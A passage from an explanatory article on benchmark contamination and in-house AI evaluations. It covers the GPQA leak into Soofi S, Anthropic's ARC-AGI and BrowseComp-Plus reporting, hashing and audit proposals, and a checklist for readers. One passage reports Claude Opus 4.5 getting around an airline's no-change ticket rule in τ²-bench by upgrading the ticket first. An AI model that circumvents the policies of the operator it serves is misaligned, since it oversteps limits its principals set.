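QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data for the second phase of training, when the developers focused on high-quality sources. During that phase, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%. The developers were tracking the score, but it rose gradually and by less than the 18.3 points the model gained on the coding test HumanEval, so nothing looked wrong. Droste and colleagues say they do not consider this kind of monitoring a defense against contamination.

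Comparing Soofi S's results on similar tests might have raised suspicion. The model has the same architecture as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), it was originally 9.6 points ahead of Nemotron 3 Nano on GPQA Diamond, but the two were almost level on other tests of science and general knowledge.

| Test | Soofi S compared with Nemotron 3 Nano |
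|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (withdrawn) | +9.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | +1.2 |
| MMLU, science subjects | +1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | −0.2 |

GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so chance could account for several points of the lead. Still, we would expect this pattern from a leak. Without a version of Soofi S trained on clean data, nobody can say exactly how much the leak raised the score.

The developers removed GPQA from their results, recalculated the averages for all 16 models, and report that the rankings did not change. They also withdrew a group of tests, which they had described as "held-out", because it included GPQA. The English average for Soofi S rose from 70.1 in the first version to 77.3, probably because the tests they removed were harder than the others. A reader who compared only the two averages might think the model had improved.

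The developers now check each dataset against a list of the parts meant for training, a step that would have stopped the leak. They also search the final training data for n-grams from their tests, but that search could easily have missed GPQA questions that were reworded or in German.

The Decoder reports that Ellamind, a company in the consortium, also confirmed the results with test data it had deliberately withheld. This evidence is useful, but it is an in-house evaluation by a company that helped build the model, and the article doesn't give the number of test items or the scores.

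### Anthropic's correction on ARC-AGI

When the training data are private, outsiders usually learn of a mistake only if the developer reports it, as Anthropic did in its card for Claude Opus 4.5. The mistake involved ARC-AGI-1, a test in which a model sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes some of the puzzles, divided into training and test sets, and keeps others private.

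Anthropic first wrote that it had trained Opus 4.5 only on the public training set. In a correction dated November 24, 2025, it said it had used a reshuffled split drawn from both the public training set and the public test set. The original card also included a chart of scores on the public test set. Anthropic replaced those scores with the foundation's own results on puzzles the foundation had kept back, where the model scored 80.0%.

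Training on the public puzzles is not cheating if the developer discloses it and reports scores on other puzzles. One reason to disclose it is that familiarity with the format may raise those scores. The 80.0% score was still usable after the correction because Anthropic had not trained on the puzzles used to measure it. If ARC-AGI-1 had been an in-house set with no puzzles held outside the company, Anthropic would have had no outside result to put in the chart.

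The mistake also shows that a developer can be wrong about its own training data. Zhang and colleagues had warned that companies may not keep precise records of everything that goes into each training stage. Descriptions of the test can be wrong too. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had described a change to the grading of a test called BenchCAD, although the published scores came from runs made before that change. Readers should check whether a report has a list of corrections, and should not count such a list against the developer.

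### An advantage without shared items

An in-house set can favor its maker's own model even if no test item, answer or source document is in the training data. The same company chose what to teach the model and what to test, and often employed the same people to write the training examples and the test items.

Suppose the contractors who wrote the question about Anna's change at the fruit stall also wrote 5,000 training questions about other price boards. The developer's model would learn their habits, such as giving every answer in euros with two decimal places. A competing model might do the same arithmetic but answer "2.3", which a strict grader would mark wrong. Shared source material has a similar effect. A model trained on a company's manuals learns the company's product names and abbreviations, even if no test item comes from those manuals.

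Experiments with public benchmarks suggest that this kind of familiarity can raise scores substantially. When Llama 3 trained on part of TruthfulQA, as described earlier, its score on the rest of the test rose by 47.6 points. Soofi S may be a milder example. QA-base was designed to train it on practice questions from 25 benchmarks, and Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 trained on similar data. Soofi S scored 1.6 points higher than Nemotron 3 Nano on HumanEval and 2.7 points higher on MBPP, both older coding tests, but 7.1 points lower on LBPP, a coding test designed with contamination in mind. Familiarity with the older tests could explain this pattern, but so could other differences in the training data.

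The tools provided in a test can also favor one model. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a public test in which a model answers questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. For some runs, Anthropic added a tool that opens whole documents, because it had trained Claude with such a tool for web searches. This was reasonable, since Anthropic wanted to measure performance in realistic use, and it left the tool out when comparing Claude with OpenAI's GPT-5. But a company that builds an in-house test around its own product will usually give every model the tools its own model was trained with.

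Grading can also change a ranking. Anthropic used its own grading prompt for BrowseComp-Plus because it found that the prompt marked fewer correct answers as wrong. When Anthropic regraded GPT-5's answers, their score rose from 70.12% to 72.89%, matching Opus 4.5's best score. If Anthropic had regraded only its own model's answers, Opus 4.5 would have appeared 2.8 points ahead. Readers can evaluate this choice because Anthropic published the grading prompt. Developers could also publish the grading prompts for their in-house tests.

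A developer can estimate the advantage by commissioning perhaps 100 extra items from people who have never worked on its training data. If its model leads a competitor by eight points on the original items but by two on the new ones, familiarity probably accounts for much of the original lead. Outsiders can make a similar comparison using public tests of the same skill, but it is less conclusive because the in-house set may measure something the public tests miss.

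### The case for and against secrecy

Publishing the items would let outsiders look for these problems, but it would also let web crawlers collect the answers. As the GPQA case shows, even developers who mean to avoid a public test can train on it by mistake. A developer that publishes its items can therefore no longer rely on them to test future models.

A less obvious drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot find mistakes in the test. In one section of τ²-bench, a public benchmark from the company Sierra, the model acts as a customer service agent for an airline that does not allow changes to its cheapest tickets. Opus 4.5 found ways around this rule, such as upgrading the ticket before changing the flight, and the test counted these as failures. Anthropic corrected this and several other problems with the tasks and grading.

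| Model | Original airline section | Corrected version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% | 14.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% | 7.4 |

The corrections may all be justified, but they helped Anthropic's newest model the most. Because the benchmark is public, Anthropic could submit the changes to the benchmark's owners, and others can check them. If a company revised an in-house test this way, readers might see only the 87.8%.

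Keeping a test private may also extend its useful life less than developers hope. A study by EvalEval, a coalition of AI evaluation researchers, found that private benchmarks saturate about as fast as public ones. Leaks should affect public tests more, so this suggests that leaked items are not the main reason scores approach the maximum. However, private and public tests may differ in other ways that affect how quickly they saturate. Scores on public tests could also still be inflated, because contamination can add several points even while models make real progress. Readers also cannot use the finding to determine whether a particular in-house set has leaked.

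### Ways to let outsiders check

The easiest form of partial disclosure is for a developer to publish a hash of each item when it freezes the evaluation set. If the developer later shows the items to an auditor or retires them, anyone who sees them can confirm that they have not changed. Separate hashes also make it harder to drop items quietly, for example by removing 24 questions that the model got wrong and describing them as contaminated. The developer should add a long random string to each item before hashing it, so that nobody can confirm a guess at the item's content. A hash cannot show that an item was absent from the training data.

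A developer could also publish hashes of short runs of words from the test, so that other companies could filter it out of their own training data. But someone could then hash every eight-word run in a large collection of web pages and look for matches, which would reveal any passages the test borrows from public text.

Published sample items help readers judge what a test measures and how good its questions are. The developer should choose them at random, since it might otherwise pick the best ones. If 10% of a large set is flawed, a random sample of 20 items has an 88% chance of including at least one flawed item. The developer should leave the published items out of future scores.

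Verifying the search for contamination requires an outside auditor with access to the test items and the training data, because hashes and samples can't verify it. The auditor could work on the developer's machines so that nothing leaves the company, and could plant altered copies of test items and count how many the search finds. The main weakness is that the auditor depends on the developer's list of data sources. If the list has the kind of error that Anthropic made about ARC-AGI, the auditor may search the wrong data. The choice of auditor also matters, since a partner like Ellamind has a stake in the result.

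The developer could instead have a third party keep the set and run the tests, as the ARC Prize Foundation does. The developer then can't use the items to tune its model or drop the ones its model gets wrong. But it also can't search its training data for items it has never seen, and the third party has no access to that data. To allow the search, the third party could give the developer hashes of short runs of words from the items under a confidentiality agreement. The agreement should also forbid the developer from storing items that reach its servers during testing.

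Most developers could publish hashes and a few sample items with every in-house result with little effort. Arranging an audit or having an outside party hold the evaluation set takes much more work, and makes the most sense when an important claim depends on the score, such as a claim that a model is safe to release.

### A checklist for readers

You can use the checklist below for any in-house result. The right-hand column applies it to an internal search benchmark described in the Opus 4.5 card. Anthropic used this set of difficult information-retrieval problems to test whether a model does better when it directs other models, called subagents, that search the web for it.

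Opus 4.5 scored 74.8% on its own, 87.0% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as its subagents, and 85.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its subagents. Sonnet 4.5 scored 66.5% when it directed the same subagents.

| Question | Anthropic's internal search benchmark |
|---|---|
| How many items are there, and who wrote them from what sources? | Not stated |
| Did the developer search its training data for the items and answers? | Unclear; Anthropic filtered for "the evaluations we benchmark" but does not mention this one |
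| Did the search cover every training stage? | Not stated |
| How many items matched, and what is the score without them? | Not stated |
| Did the developer use the set to make decisions while building the model? | Not stated |
| Could the model look up answers during the test? | The subagents could search the web; Anthropic describes a check for copied answers on another test, but not on this one |
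| Who or what graded the answers? | Not stated |
| Did other companies' models take the test under the same conditions? | Anthropic reports results only for Claude models |
| Can outsiders check any of the items? | Anthropic provides no samples or hashes |
| How large a leak would it take to explain the result? | At least 56% of the items, for the lead of Opus 4.5 over Sonnet 4.5 |

Readers can work out the last line themselves. If a leak is the only reason one model leads another, and the leading model gets every leaked item right, then

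share of items leaked = lead ÷ (100 − the other model's score).

Opus 4.5 led Sonnet 4.5 by 18.9 points when both directed the same subagents. A leak could explain that lead only if it covered 56% of the benchmark (18.9 ÷ (100 − 66.5)) and benefited only Opus 4.5, which seems unlikely. But a leak of just 0.7% of the tasks could explain Grok 4.6's 0.4-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on CursorBench 4.1.

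The long list of missing information limits what a reader can conclude, but it is not evidence that the benchmark leaked. The benefit of subagents is the most believable result, because any answers Opus 4.5 had memorized would have helped it with or without subagents. The lead over Sonnet 4.5 is probably real too, but some of it could come from training on similar tasks. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how difficult the problems are, so the scores are hard to interpret, and an 87.0% here can't be compared with another company's score on a different test.

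Anthropic calculated its error margins from three to eight attempts at each problem, so the margins show how much the results vary between attempts. Without knowing the number of problems, a reader can't tell how much the score might change with a different set of problems.

### A model disclosure

A developer could answer nearly all these questions in one paragraph. The example below uses the invented 400-item set from the discussion of score inflation and adds more invented details.

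> We wrote the 400 items between January and April 2026, using photographs that our staff took and never published. None of the writers has worked on our training data. We searched for the images, questions, answers and source documents in the data from every training stage except vision-encoder training, which another company did without releasing its data. We looked for matches using 8-grams, multilingual text embeddings and copy-detection embeddings, and a language model on our own machines judged the possible matches. In a trial, this search found 91 of 100 altered copies. After training, we discovered 24 of the items in a late delivery of fine-tuning data. The model scores 62.1% on all 400 items and 60.0% on the other 376. Another company's model also scored higher on the 24 items than on the rest, so we estimate that the leak raised the full score by about 1.1 points, with a plausible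 range of 0 to 2.3. We used this set to choose between checkpoints. On a second set of 200 items, which we did not use until we had fixed every setting, the model scores 59.5%. We gave three other companies' models the same tools and grading prompt, under contracts that forbid storing the items. We published a hash of every item on May 4, 2026. The appendix contains the grading prompt and 20 items chosen at random, which we will not use again.
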